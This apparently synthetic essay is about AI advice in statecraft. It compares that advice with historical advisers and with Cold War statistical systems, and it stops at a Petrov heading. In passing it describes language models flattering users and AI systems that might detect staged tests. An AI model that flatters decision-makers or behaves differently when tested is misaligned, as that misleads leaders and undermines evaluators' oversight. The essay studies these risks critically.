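# AI, history and human judgement in statecraft, and the risk of deferring to machines

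## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Statecraft is the conduct of a state's affairs by its leaders, above all diplomacy, strategy and the use of force. Leaders have always relied on advisers, and some of their advice now comes from artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this advice comes through decision-support systems, software that gathers information, predicts outcomes or recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. Some of these systems contain a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and draft analysis in ordinary language. The central question is when such help improves a leader's judgement and when it turns into deference, where the leader adopts a machine's recommendation without independently judging its merits.

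### Five steps of delegation

Suppose a prime minister has one hour to decide whether her navy should stop a foreign cargo ship. Her intelligence service suspects that the ship carries parts for a nuclear weapons programme. After that hour, the ship will be in the waters of the country that ordered the parts, where the navy cannot follow. Boarding the ship might stop the delivery, but it might also reveal only tractor parts, get someone killed, or start a clash with the state whose flag the ship flies.

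An AI system could do a little of her work or nearly all of it.

| Step | What the system supplies | What the prime minister still does |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The ship's owner, route, manifest and past port calls; the law on boarding | Works out what the facts mean and what could follow |
| Forecast | The chance that the cargo is what the service suspects, or that the flag state will retaliate | Thinks of possible responses and weighs them |
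| Options | A list: board, shadow the ship, ask the flag state for consent to inspect, let it pass | Compares the options and chooses |
| Recommendation | "Board now", with reasons | Accepts or refuses |
| Decision | An order to the warship | Nothing, unless she intervenes in time |

Engineers have long used scales of this sort. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a navy might automate all its ship tracking but leave every decision to people. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of software developers, uses a single five-level scale ordered by who decides and who acts. On that scale, every row of the table except the last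 would count as one level, decision support. That is too coarse for statecraft, because it does not distinguish a prime minister who receives a list of port calls from one who receives the words "board now".

A single scale can't fully describe delegation. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, treats delegation as having several dimensions: how much of the task the AI performs, how involved the person stays, and how much the AI directs the activity. One prime minister might spend an hour questioning a recommendation with her staff, while another reads it in the car and signs. Both have received a recommendation, and both count as a "human in the loop", the usual term for an arrangement in which a person must approve an action before a machine carries it out.

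The early steps also shape the later ones. If the list of options omits a request to the flag state, the prime minister may see only a choice between boarding the ship and losing it, and the software will have made much of the decision before she begins. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, make their main distinction at a later step, between automated systems that could start a conflict on their own and decision-support systems that leave the final decision to people. They add that even decision-support systems may displace some of the people in the chain below the leader, who in this example might include the analyst who doubted the manifest.

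### How a language model produces advice

Suppose the prime minister's staff give a language model the manifest, a few intelligence reports and a question about the cargo. The model processes text in short pieces called tokens. Using patterns learned in training, it calculates how probable each possible next token is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Erskine and Miller infer from this that such systems do not seek the truth. In their view, a model always makes things up, and the result sometimes happens to match reality.

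That conclusion is stronger than the mechanism warrants. A system can hardly predict text about shipping well unless it has learned many facts about shipping, and developers also train models on problems with checkable answers and connect them to databases. The models' answers are often right, but the prose reads just as smoothly when they are wrong. For example, the manifest might list vacuum pumps, which both food factories and uranium enrichment plants use. A paragraph linking the pumps to a weapons programme is a plausible continuation of a file full of intelligence reports, whether or not the link is real.

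A well-written brief from a human adviser is at least weak evidence of work, because writing one takes time and some knowledge of the subject. Someone using a language model needs much less of either. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing lead readers to mistake polish for reliability, while the models cannot reliably signal their own uncertainty. Professionals make this mistake too. The paper cites lawyers who submitted a court brief with six non-existent cases that a model had generated. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* relays CNN's account, from four unnamed sources, that US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in 2026 because of a false chatbot-assisted report that was "formatted like any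 other".

Language models also show sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. A prime minister who asks "How soon can we board?" reveals which answer would please her. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which agreeable answers strengthen the user's existing beliefs and discourage the user from re-examining them.

Targeting and forecasting systems, unlike chatbots, answer a narrow question in a fixed form, such as a label on an image or a probability. The US military's Maven Smart System identifies targets by combining computer vision, which recognises objects in images, with machine learning and the merging of data from many sources. A forecasting system searches past records for patterns and applies them to new data. Erskine and Miller mention reports that contractors working with US special forces have tested such tools for anticipating attacks.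 Operators of both kinds of system can calculate an error rate by comparing many past outputs with what turned out to be true. The rate holds only while new cases resemble the old ones, and a smuggler who learns what the software looks for will change his habits. No single error rate describes a chatbot, because it accepts almost any question.

A single briefing can use both kinds of system. A classifier might give the ship a score of 0.7 for its resemblance to known smugglers, and a language model might then write that the ship is "very likely" carrying contraband, which is a different and stronger claim. Suppliers are already combining the two technologies. Erskine and Miller describe a November 2024 partnership through which the data-analytics firm Palantir and the AI company Anthropic offered Anthropic's Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies.

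### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that it takes two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a navy lets a smuggler through because its tracking software did not flag the ship. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong guidance, as when the navy boards a harmless ship because the software flagged it.

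Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. A prime minister shows it if she follows an admiral's hunches instead of a well-tested cargo classifier with a better record.

Calibrated reliance means following a machine's advice where it is likely to be right and overruling it where it is likely to be wrong. The prime minister might accept the system's identification of the ship, because it seldom makes mistakes at that task, but set aside its estimate of the flag state's reaction, because it has no track record of predicting such reactions.

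Kahn and colleagues devised a way to measure these ideas. In their experiment, participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice, and could then change their answer. When the advice contradicted the first answer, there were four possible results.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct use | Automation bias (commission) |
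| The person rejects it | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

The two failures are separate. Someone who takes less bad advice does not automatically take more good advice, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that each failure may need its own remedy. They acknowledge that their measure of aversion is rough, because people may stick to a first answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine.

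Using the table requires a known right answer, and judging a person's habits with it requires many trials. A prime minister deciding about one ship has neither. She could overrule the system for excellent reasons and still be wrong. If she obeyed it thoughtlessly and it turned out to be right, the table would count that as correct use, though it is plainly deference. A person can also defer to a machine without much faith in it. Ibrahim and colleagues separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour, and point out that people sometimes rely on a system to save time or effort. A leader with ten minutes left may follow the software's recommendation while doubting it.

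### Why advice on statecraft is hard to judge

*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) explains why foreign policy rarely allows the kinds of tests used for AI in medicine and chess. A hospital can test a diagnostic program on thousands of patients whose illness later became clear. A chess program can play millions of games under fixed rules, with every piece visible and an agreed definition of winning.

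There are few comparable cases. According to *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), AI depends on plentiful data and many opportunities for training, whereas war is rare and unpredictable. Navies have boarded many ships, but hardly any with this cargo and this flag during this quarrel. The possible moves are also open-ended. Pozniak and Sania write that states, unlike players of the board game *Diplomacy*, can bargain away the institutions that enforce the rules.

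Unlike diseases, opponents in statecraft deceive. A smuggler forges manifests, and the flag state may bluff about what it would do after a boarding. Governments misrepresent both their actions and their preferences, and so try to hide the facts on which good advice depends. Pozniak and Sania add that governments may learn to exploit weaknesses in the models their counterparts use.

People disagree about the goal. The prime minister wants to keep the parts from arriving, avoid a fight, stay within the law and hold her government together, and no formula converts one of these aims into another. A forecast of success also depends on the goal. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, asks whether success for Ukraine would mean retaking Crimea, recovering all the territory that Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state.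 A percentage chance of success means nothing until someone makes the political choice among these definitions.

Outcomes may take years to show. Renic gives the example of the 2011 intervention in Libya, where NATO's military victory over the Gaddafi regime was never in doubt. Renic argues that a decision-support system would surely have predicted that victory, but the country then disintegrated politically. Even years later, nobody can see what would have happened if the leader had chosen differently. If the prime minister lets the ship go and no bomb ever appears, she may never learn whether the parts were on board.

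Someone must also answer for the decision. The prime minister can face questions in parliament about a boarding that went wrong, and a computer cannot take her place. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders who imagine a reasoning agent behind the text will hold the machine responsible and excuse themselves. Many of the people affected live abroad and cannot object by voting.

There is little public research on how AI performs in statecraft. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 research records and found 12 papers that tested AI on statecraft or a stand-in for it. Five concerned real-world statecraft, and the other seven used stand-ins such as the game *Diplomacy*. The true number is probably higher, because the screening covered mainly titles and abstracts, and governments may hold secret evaluations.

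Human advisers face all of these difficulties too. Renic criticises machine advice on war, but he begins with the "dismal historical record" of people, who have repeatedly overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated the losses. In February 2022, for example, Russian and Western experts widely expected Ukraine to fall quickly. The difficulties also affect some of the five steps more than others. Anyone can check whether a manifest lists vacuum pumps, but no test can settle whether a government should risk a clash over them. Pozniak and Sania therefore propose evaluating AI on bounded tasks, such as mapping the parties' interests or drawing up options, and returning responsibility to an accountable person at each point.

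### Three positions

Some writers would defer more to AI. In *Against Against Handover*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander finds it plausible that people would be well served by AIs in positions of control, even as legislators, if those AIs are aligned, meaning that they reliably act in human interests.

Others would combine machine analysis with human judgement. In *Genesis* (2024), Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie suggest that AI may find solutions people could not have imagined. They also warn that government by reason alone could break up a state, because political communities rest partly on history and emotion.

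A third group would keep machines out of the most serious decisions. Renic comes close to this view, arguing that AI is likely to suffocate the moral and political wisdom that the responsible use of force depends on.

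## Rulers and their advisers before computers

The idea of handing power to a better judge is much older than computers, and so is the difficulty of recognising one.

### Should the people who know be in charge?

In *The Republic*, written in Athens in the fourth century BC, Plato has his teacher Socrates argue that states will have no rest from their troubles until philosophers become kings or kings become philosophers. By philosophers he means people who know what justice and goodness are, rather than merely having opinions about them. He supports the idea with a story about a ship. The captain is big and strong, but he is a little deaf, sees poorly and knows little about navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none has learned to steer and all insist that steering can't be taught. They drug the captain, take over the ship and praise whoever helped them as a true seaman. They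 dismiss the real pilot, who has studied the stars and the winds, as a stargazer.

Plato concludes that people who need governing should go to someone able to govern, just as the sick go to a doctor. People on a ship usually agree on a destination, and the pilot's skill gets them there, but people in politics often disagree about their goals, which weakens the comparison. Plato answers that philosophers know the good itself and can therefore choose the goals too, but this helps only if such knowledge exists and somebody has it. He also doesn't solve the problem that the crew cannot tell a pilot from a stargazer, because they lack the knowledge needed to do so.

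A prime minister with an AI adviser has the same problem as the crew. If she cannot work out how a foreign government will react to a boarding, she cannot tell from reading the machine's answer whether the answer is right. Plato trusts the philosopher as someone who loves truth, hates falsehood, cares little for money and has matured through years of education. Those reasons are harder to apply to software. Scott Alexander's case for handing control to AIs holds only if they are aligned, so it needs a similar assurance about their character, but nobody can watch an AI grow up as they could a person.

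Plato also describes a false adviser, a man who looks after a large and powerful beast, learns which sounds soothe or enrage it, and calls this knowledge wisdom. He calls things good when the beast likes them. Plato was attacking teachers who charged money to repeat the public's own opinions, but the description also fits sycophantic chatbots.

Aristotle, Plato's pupil, answered him in the third book of the *Politics*. He suggests that many ordinary people may judge better together than the few best, just as a feast to which many contribute can be better than a dinner that one person pays for. Different listeners understand different parts of a piece of music, and together they understand the whole. Aristotle doubts that this is true of every group, since otherwise the argument would apply to animals too. He concludes that the people should elect officials and call them to account, but should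 not hold the great offices individually.

Aristotle then considers an objection that Plato might have made. Only a doctor can judge whether another doctor treated a patient well, so it seems only experts should choose or review experts. He replies that a group may still judge as well as an expert. He adds that in some arts the maker is not the best judge of the work. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

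This gives a leader some standing to judge an expert system that knows more than she does, and it gives citizens the same standing to judge the leader. But a householder learns about the house by living in it. She discovers in the first winter that the roof leaks, and may need a builder to tell her why. A government that boards a ship or invades a country learns this way only after it has acted. Aristotle's argument therefore works better for reviewing advisers over several years than for judging one urgent recommendation.

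The benefit of consulting several advisers also depends on their making different mistakes. Suppose three advisers are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will then be right about 65% of the time. If the three are copies of one language model and make the same mistakes, their agreement may look reassuring, but the majority will still be right only 60% of the time.

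Aristotle also compares rule by a wise man with rule by written law. The law has no passions, whereas anger and desire can distort the judgement of even the best ruler. But the law is written in general terms, and its writers cannot foresee every case. Defenders of personal rule say that nobody wants a doctor who works from a book. Aristotle gives the other side's reply, that a patient who suspects his enemies have bribed the doctor would rather have the book. He himself thinks that good laws should be supreme and that officials should decide only what the laws cannot settle precisely. Like a law, a computer program does not get angry or take bribes, and it may fail in a case that its makers did not foresee. But citizens can read a law and argue about it before it applies to them, which they cannot do with a language model, and the model's developer can change it without asking them.

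### Croesus tests the oracles

A ruler who cannot recognise expertise by looking might test for it. The Greek historian Herodotus, in the *Histories* (A. D. Godley's translation, 1920), tells how Croesus did this. Croesus, a sixth-century BC king of Lydia, in what is now western Turkey, was worried about the growing power of Persia under Cyrus and wanted to know whether to attack. He planned to ask an oracle, a shrine where a god was supposed to answer questions through a priest or priestess, but first he wanted to know which oracles were genuine.

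Croesus sent envoys to seven oracles. On the hundredth day after leaving home, each envoy was to ask what Croesus was doing at that moment and write down the reply. On that day Croesus cut up a tortoise and a lamb and boiled them together in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid, which he thought nobody could guess. The priestess at Delphi replied that she could smell tortoise and lamb cooking in bronze. Croesus decided that Delphi and the oracle of Amphiaraus were both genuine, although Herodotus could find no record of Amphiaraus's answer. He sent both rich gifts and asked them about the war, and later asked Delphi about his reign.

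| Question | Answer | How Croesus could check it |
|---|---|---|
| What is Croesus doing today? | Boiling a tortoise and a lamb in bronze | He already knew |
| Should he attack Persia? | If he does, he will destroy a great empire | Only by attacking |
| Will his reign be long? | It will last until a mule is king of the Medes | Only by waiting |

Herodotus writes that Croesus was delighted because he took the great empire to be Persia. He also assumed that no mule would ever be a king, but the mule stood for Cyrus, who had a Median mother and a Persian father. Croesus invaded, fought a bloody battle without a clear winner, went home to gather allies for the spring and dismissed his hired soldiers. Cyrus followed him at once and captured his capital, Sardis, after a fourteen-day siege, so the empire that Croesus destroyed was his own.

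The Roman writer Cicero thought the whole story of the oracles was invented. But as Herodotus tells it, the test was good in several ways. Croesus knew the right answer, kept it secret, put the same question to every oracle and got the replies in writing. The meal was too odd for a lucky guess to be believable, so the test established that Delphi had some means of knowing about a distant event.

Croesus's test did not establish that Delphi could predict a war, since knowing what is happening now is different from knowing what will happen later. It also didn't show that an oracle with such knowledge would share it plainly, or test how well Croesus could interpret an answer. He understood the verse about the tortoise because he knew what he had cooked, but he had only his hopes to guide him when he read the answer about the empire.

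That answer was also very hard to prove wrong, because if two great empires fight until one falls, the prophecy comes true whoever wins. After his defeat, Croesus sent his chains to Delphi and asked whether the god was ashamed. The priestess replied that he should have asked whose empire the god meant. He should have, but his reading was not stupid. The oracles had also told him to make friends with the most powerful of the Greeks, advice that made more sense if he was going to win.

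Croesus got better advice from a Lydian named Sandanis, who pointed out that the Persians wore leather, drank water and had nothing worth taking. Croesus would therefore gain little if he won and lose everything if he was defeated. He could examine each step of this argument without having to trust Sandanis. Instead he followed the oracle at Delphi, which had an impressive record but had given him no reasons.

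Officials repeat Croesus's test when they ask a language model questions about treaties or shipping records to which they already know the answers. Good results justify relying on the model for those subjects, but not for predicting how a foreign government will respond to the boarding of a ship. Officials do have a large advantage over Croesus, who had to send an embassy across the Aegean for every question. They can try a model on thousands of past cases and, within seconds, ask it to clarify an ambiguous answer. This helps little if they don't want to know the answer. Delphi told Croesus that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked Persia. He sent the oracle another question, but he asked how long he would reign instead of whose empire it meant.

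### Ministers and flatterers

In *The Prince*, an early sixteenth-century handbook for rulers, Niccolò Machiavelli discusses advisers who have interests of their own. He sorts minds into those that understand things unaided, those that can appreciate what others have understood, and those that can do neither. A prince with the second kind of mind can manage, because he can still recognise when his minister's work is good and praise it, and correct it when it is bad.

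Machiavelli judges a minister by whose interests he thinks about. A man who seeks his own profit in everything, he says, will never be a good minister. Once the prince has found a good minister, he should keep him honest by giving him enough honours, wealth and responsibility that he has no reason to want more and good reason to fear change. The minister must also see that he depends on the prince.

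Flatterers present a dilemma, which Machiavelli takes up in the next chapter of *The Prince*. The only protection against them is to let people know that the truth does not offend you, but if everyone may tell a prince the truth, they stop respecting him. He proposes a middle course:

1. Choose a few wise people, and allow only them to speak the truth freely.
2. Let them speak only about what you ask, but ask them about everything.
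3. Listen patiently, and show each of them that you will value him more the more freely he speaks.
4. If you find that one of them has held back the truth, let him feel your anger.
5. Reach your own conclusion.
6. Then listen to nobody else, and stick to what you have decided.

The emperor Maximilian, by contrast, told nobody his plans and asked for no opinions. His courtiers discovered each plan only when he began to carry it out. They then objected, and he gave way. He undid one day what he had done the day before, so nobody could rely on his decisions.

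Machiavelli concludes that a prince who is not wise himself will never be well advised. His advisers will disagree, each with his own interests in mind, and the prince will be unable to reconcile them or see through them. Machiavelli's one exception is an unwise prince who hands everything to one very prudent man. That prince might be well governed at first, but the man would soon take the state from him.

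If "wise" means "expert", this rule is too strong, since by Machiavelli's own account the second kind of mind is good enough. If it means being able to tell good advice from bad, the rule is hard to dispute, and it applies equally to a prime minister with conflicting forecasts from three AI systems.

Machiavelli's test of a minister is less useful for an AI model. The model does not hope for an estate, and a prime minister's anger gives it no reason to be frank. She should ask instead about the interests of the company that built it because, unlike a good minister, the company serves many customers, perhaps including a rival government. Machiavelli's only objection to depending entirely on one prudent adviser is that the adviser will seize power. A prudent AI with no ambition would remove that objection, and a lazy prince could defer to it for the rest of his life. Critics of such an arrangement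 must therefore argue that the AI is not so prudent, that it has aims of its own, or, following Aristotle, that the people who live under a government's decisions should judge them, as the people who live in a house judge the house.

In *The Two Handles*, written in China in the third century BC, Han Feizi is even more suspicious of ministers than Machiavelli is. Machiavelli wants a few chosen advisers to speak freely, whereas Han Feizi wants the ruler to hide what he wants to hear, because ministers who know what a ruler wants will pretend to have it. He gives the example of King Ling of Chu, who liked slim waists and whose state filled with people starving themselves. Han Feizi's advice applies almost unchanged to people using language models. Staff can ask a model for the arguments for and against boarding a ship instead of asking how soon the navy can board, and they can leave the leader's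 preference out of the question.

Han Feizi also tells the ruler to compare words with results. A minister makes a proposal, the ruler gives him a task that fits it, and the reward depends on whether the outcome matches what the minister said. The ruler punishes ministers who achieve less than they promised, but also those who achieve more. Punishing a minister for exceeding his promise is harsh, but it is sensible to hold forecasters to the same standard. A system that gives a 60% chance to events that happen 90% of the time misleads its users, even when they welcome the outcomes. Burton Watson explains in his introduction to *Han Feizi* that rulers needed such checks because their governments had grown too large for them to oversee everything in person.

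His rules also require officials to keep to their own jobs. Marquis Zhao of Han once fell asleep drunk, and the keeper of the royal hat put a robe over him because he looked cold. When the marquis woke up, he punished the keeper of the robe for neglecting his duty and the keeper of the hat for going beyond his. If a navy buys a system to list port calls and it adds "board now" at the bottom, the system is like the keeper of the hat. The recommendation may be good, but nobody decided to delegate it to the system.

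The two handles of the title are reward and punishment, and Han Feizi warns the ruler never to let a minister hold either. Duke Jian let his minister Tian Chang hand out favours, and Tian Chang won a following and assassinated the duke. A government that buys a finished AI model starts with little power to reward or punish it. The developer has already shaped the model's behaviour, partly by rewarding some answers in training, and the government can usually do little more than threaten to cancel the contract.

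A ruler could read Han Feizi and still not follow his advice. Watson relates that the king of Qin greatly admired Han Feizi's writings and welcomed him at court. The minister Li Ssu, once Han Feizi's fellow student, then persuaded the king that Han Feizi was loyal to another state. The king imprisoned Han Feizi, and Li Ssu sent him poison before the king could change his mind.

### How many counsellors, and how to test them

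In the *Arthashastra*, an ancient Indian manual of government, Kautilya advises kings to consult three or four ministers. He argues that a king who consults only one gets no clear answer to a complicated question, and the minister acts without restraint. Two ministers may join forces against the king or ruin him by quarrelling, and more than four make it hard to reach a decision or keep a secret. The king may question them separately or together, and he should judge their ability by the reasons they give. A modern leader could do the same with several AI systems from different developers, although a system's stated reasons, like a minister's, may not be what produced the advice.

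The manual also describes secret tests of character. The king pretends to dismiss a priest, who then sends spies to invite each minister to join a plot against the throne. Other agents offer money, claim that the queen is in love with the minister, or play on his fear after a staged arrest. Kautilya worries that such tests can corrupt a sound mind, which may never recover, so he forbids using the king or queen as bait. People who test software have less reason to worry about this, since they can run the test on a copy and then delete it. Like the king's spies, though, they learn little if the subject realises that the situation is staged.

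Under this scheme, each test qualifies a minister only for a particular kind of work. Those who refuse the money may collect revenue, and those who resist the religious appeal may serve in the courts. Only those who pass every test may become prime ministers. Croesus, by contrast, tested an oracle once and then let it advise him on a war.

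## Computers and statistics in Cold War decisions, 1961 to 1988

Rulers in Han Feizi's time checked ministers' words against results because they could not oversee a whole government in person. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, had the same difficulty overseeing the Vietnam War and turned to statistics and computers. Moïse notes in *The War in Numbers* that McNamara had made his name by applying statistics to air operations in the Second World War. At the Pentagon he promoted systems analysis, which compares policies by estimating the costs and effects of each.

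### Counting bodies in Vietnam

The United States was defending South Vietnam against the National Liberation Front (NLF), a communist-led insurgency also known as the Viet Cong, and against the North Vietnamese army. A guerrilla war has no front line, so officials looked for other signs of progress. Their own efforts were the easiest thing to count. In 1964, for example, American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. According to Moïse, the patrols then concentrated on crowded waters, where they could search many boats quickly, rather than on places where they were more likely to find the enemy.

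What leaders wanted to hear also affected the figures. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau used the kind of statistics that McNamara trusted to show that the war was going badly. McNamara was furious and asked the secretary of state to make sure it did not happen again. By December he was admitting that the war was going badly.

The decision to send combat troops to Vietnam in 1965 owed much to historical analogies, especially with Korea, but the strategy that followed depended on numbers. American commanders hoped to inflict losses faster than the enemy could replace them. To measure these losses, the US headquarters in Saigon (MACV) relied mainly on counts of enemy bodies. For every 100 known dead it added 28 more, and later 35, to allow for wounded men who would die or never fight again.

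A low body count could harm an officer's chances of promotion. Some officers counted dead civilians as enemy soldiers, and others invented figures. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led US forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, recalled that when he had no number to report, callers on the radio told him to make one up.

Moïse nevertheless thinks that the total for enemy losses may not have been too high. Bombs, artillery and disease killed many fighters whose bodies the Americans never saw, and these deaths may have offset the ones that units falsely reported. If so, the total was right by luck, but a commander still could not use the counts to judge which battalion was fighting well, because some battalions lied more than others.

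Historians disagree about how much the body count mattered. *A Problem of Metrics* (Daddis, 2009) rejects the common view that it was the army's main measure of success, citing the vast number of reports on other subjects. War on the Rocks describes dozens of data systems and says headquarters was fairly realistic about the count's accuracy. On that account, the deeper problem was that, without a clearer strategy, nobody could tell which measures mattered.

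Estimates of the enemy's strength were also badly distorted, with more obvious consequences. In 1967 MACV's intelligence chief wanted to raise the estimate for guerrillas and militia by more than half and to roughly double the estimate for political workers. General William Westmoreland, MACV's commander, blocked the change because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react. The official total was then 297,000, but the lowest figures that analysts could defend implied a total of well over 400,000. MACV avoided a higher total by leaving out the militias and political workers, and the official figure fell to 235,852 in October.

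Pressure for low figures then spread to the estimates of regular troops. On 31 January 1968, as the communists launched the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam, MACV estimated that North Vietnamese army units in the South had 55,744 troops. By July it accepted that the January figure should have been 93,501. Moïse suggests that commanders with honest figures might have taken warnings of the offensive more seriously.

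### Grading hamlets

In October 1966 McNamara asked the CIA for a computer system to measure control of the countryside. The result was the Hamlet Evaluation System, which ran from 1967 to 1973. Belcher, in *Sensing, Territory, Population*, relates that a three-person team designed and programmed it in two weeks. It worked as follows:

1. Each month, the US adviser in each district filled in a worksheet for every hamlet there.
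2. The adviser marked 18 indicators from E, the worst, to A, the best. Nine dealt with security and nine with administration, welfare and the economy. For economic programmes, E meant that none had started, and A meant that most were well advanced and popular.
3. The system averaged the 18 marks into one grade. Hamlets under clear NLF control received the separate grade VC.
4. Staff in Saigon put the results on punch cards, and machines produced monthly tables and maps for commanders and officials in Washington.

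An average can hide the information a commander needs most. A hamlet rated D on all nine security indicators and B on the other nine would receive a C overall, which officials counted as reasonably secure.

The percentages below come from Moïse's figures. They leave out hamlets that advisers failed to grade.

| Date | Hamlets graded | A, B or C | A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 11,830 | 40% | 1% |
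| January 1968 | 11,846 | 45% | 2% |
| May 1968 | 11,563 | 40% | 2% |
| January 1969 | 11,347 | 60% | 2% |
| January 1970 | 11,340 | 81% | 4% |

The grades fell after the Tet Offensive, so the system could record setbacks. Moïse thinks it was probably more realistic than the body count or the estimates of enemy strength. The large rise in 1969 partly reflects a policy of establishing at least superficial control in as many hamlets as possible before strengthening it anywhere, which suited a measure that counted hamlets.

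The list of hamlets was incomplete because the South Vietnamese government sometimes did not recognise a hamlet that the NLF fully controlled. The worksheet gave credit for government schools but not private ones, and largely ignored the work of churches and businesses. Most advisers spoke little Vietnamese and depended on local officials for information. In 1962 Edward Lansdale, a Pentagon specialist in guerrilla war, had proposed asking how villagers regarded government troops and whether they believed enemy propaganda, but MACV preferred figures for the territory and population each side controlled.

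The army hired a research company, Simulmatics, to test the system, and *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) reported the results. Students from Saigon University interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. Researchers converted the answers into grades and compared them with the advisers' grades using a correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

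| Compared with the advisers' grades | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Residents, overall | 0.07 |
| Hamlet chiefs, overall | 0.35 |
| Hamlet chiefs, security only | 0.53 |
| Hamlet chiefs, development only | 0.30 |

Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was basically sound, especially for security trends across the country. That conclusion was generous, because the residents' views had almost no relationship to the official grades, although the interviews covered only 16 of the system's 35 topics and were unreliable. The interviewers also visited no hamlets graded E or VC, which were too dangerous. About 83% of the hamlets they visited had grades of A, B or C, roughly double the national share.

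The study found no evidence that advisers were inflating their grades to look successful, although they were more optimistic than other sources, particularly about development. Belcher and Moïse, however, stress that officers had good career reasons to exaggerate. The two views can be reconciled, because Pool and colleagues relied partly on what advisers said about their own honesty and studied the system in 1967, when most superiors paid little attention to the grades. They warned that more attention from above might look like a demand for progress. Economists later named this problem Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

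At regional headquarters, Pool and colleagues found a prejudice against computer records among staff who thought the records could not give them the information they needed. They also found that 14 of 16 advisers with language training gave grades close to the researchers' own, compared with 6 of 12 without it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the computer's output depended on the knowledge of Vietnam that some officials hoped it could replace.

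### The analysts' pessimistic studies

Many studies by McNamara's analysts were bleak about the Vietnam War, although critics often blame the analysts for the false optimism of the war. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) collects the articles that the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office circulated each month.

A May 1967 article examined detailed accounts of 56 firefights. In 37 of them the enemy had attacked or ambushed American troops, and in another seven the Americans had stumbled on well-hidden positions, so the enemy had the advantage of surprise in 79% of the fights. The article concluded that the enemy could limit their losses by avoiding combat, so a strategy of wearing them down could not succeed unless American tactics changed.

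A second article, from September 1968, compared monthly deaths with the number of operations on each side. The rate of enemy attacks accounted for about 85% of the variation in both American and enemy deaths, while the rate of allied operations explained little or none. The analysts estimated that the enemy could continue for at least three more years at the loss rates of early 1968. The article used official figures for enemy deaths, which makes it weaker than the first, but both led to the same conclusion.

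About 350 copies of these reports went out each month, including to the White House, the CIA and commanders in Vietnam, and 52 of the 55 recipients who answered a questionnaire called them useful. But the office had little power over strategy. *Too Little McNamara?*, Time's review of a book by Wayne Smith and Alain Enthoven, who ran the office, says that the Joint Chiefs of Staff dismissed the office's informal studies and that the office played no part in the major decisions on the war.

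Renic argues that American leaders relied on irrelevant and often inaccurate statistics while dismissing Vietnamese history and culture. The Systems Analysis articles complicate this criticism, because good statistics did show that the strategy was failing. The statistics could show that the enemy had enough men to fight for years, but not whether they would be willing to. Judging that required some knowledge of how the Vietnamese had fought the French and, before them, the Chinese.

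### RYAN and the war scare of 1983

Soviet leaders feared a surprise nuclear attack, so in 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began a programme to detect preparations for one. It was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad looked for warning signs, and a computer model in Moscow compared the strength of the two superpowers.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, later published some of the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. Moscow told its London officers to count lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings, look for plans to evacuate officials, and monitor the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were unpaid. Gordievsky recalled that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had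 asked for them. Their reports then increased the alarm in Moscow, whereas in Vietnam the same habit of reporting what superiors asked for had produced false good news.

A 1990 review by the US president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, released in 2015, describes the computer model. The model combined about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data to score Soviet power against a fixed American score of 100. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be reasonably safe at 60 and dangerously weak below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

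Before entering any data, the designers had assumed that weakness invites attack, so a much stronger United States might be tempted to strike first. The memory of Germany's surprise invasion in 1941 made this assumption persuasive, but a comparison of strength cannot show what the stronger side intends. The designers also could not test the danger level of 40, since no nuclear power had ever attacked another with nuclear weapons.

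In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The KGB mistakenly told its offices abroad that American bases had gone on alert, and the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some aircraft in East Germany and Poland. The exercise ended without an attack by either side.

How close this came to war remains in dispute. The 1990 review concluded that the United States may have unintentionally put relations on a hair trigger. But a 1984 US intelligence assessment had judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, and the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that the war scare was largely a myth. It is unclear how much weight Soviet leaders gave to the computer's score. RYAN is good evidence that a government can build its fears into a warning system, but the case that such a system nearly started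 a war is weaker.

### Petrov's false alarm

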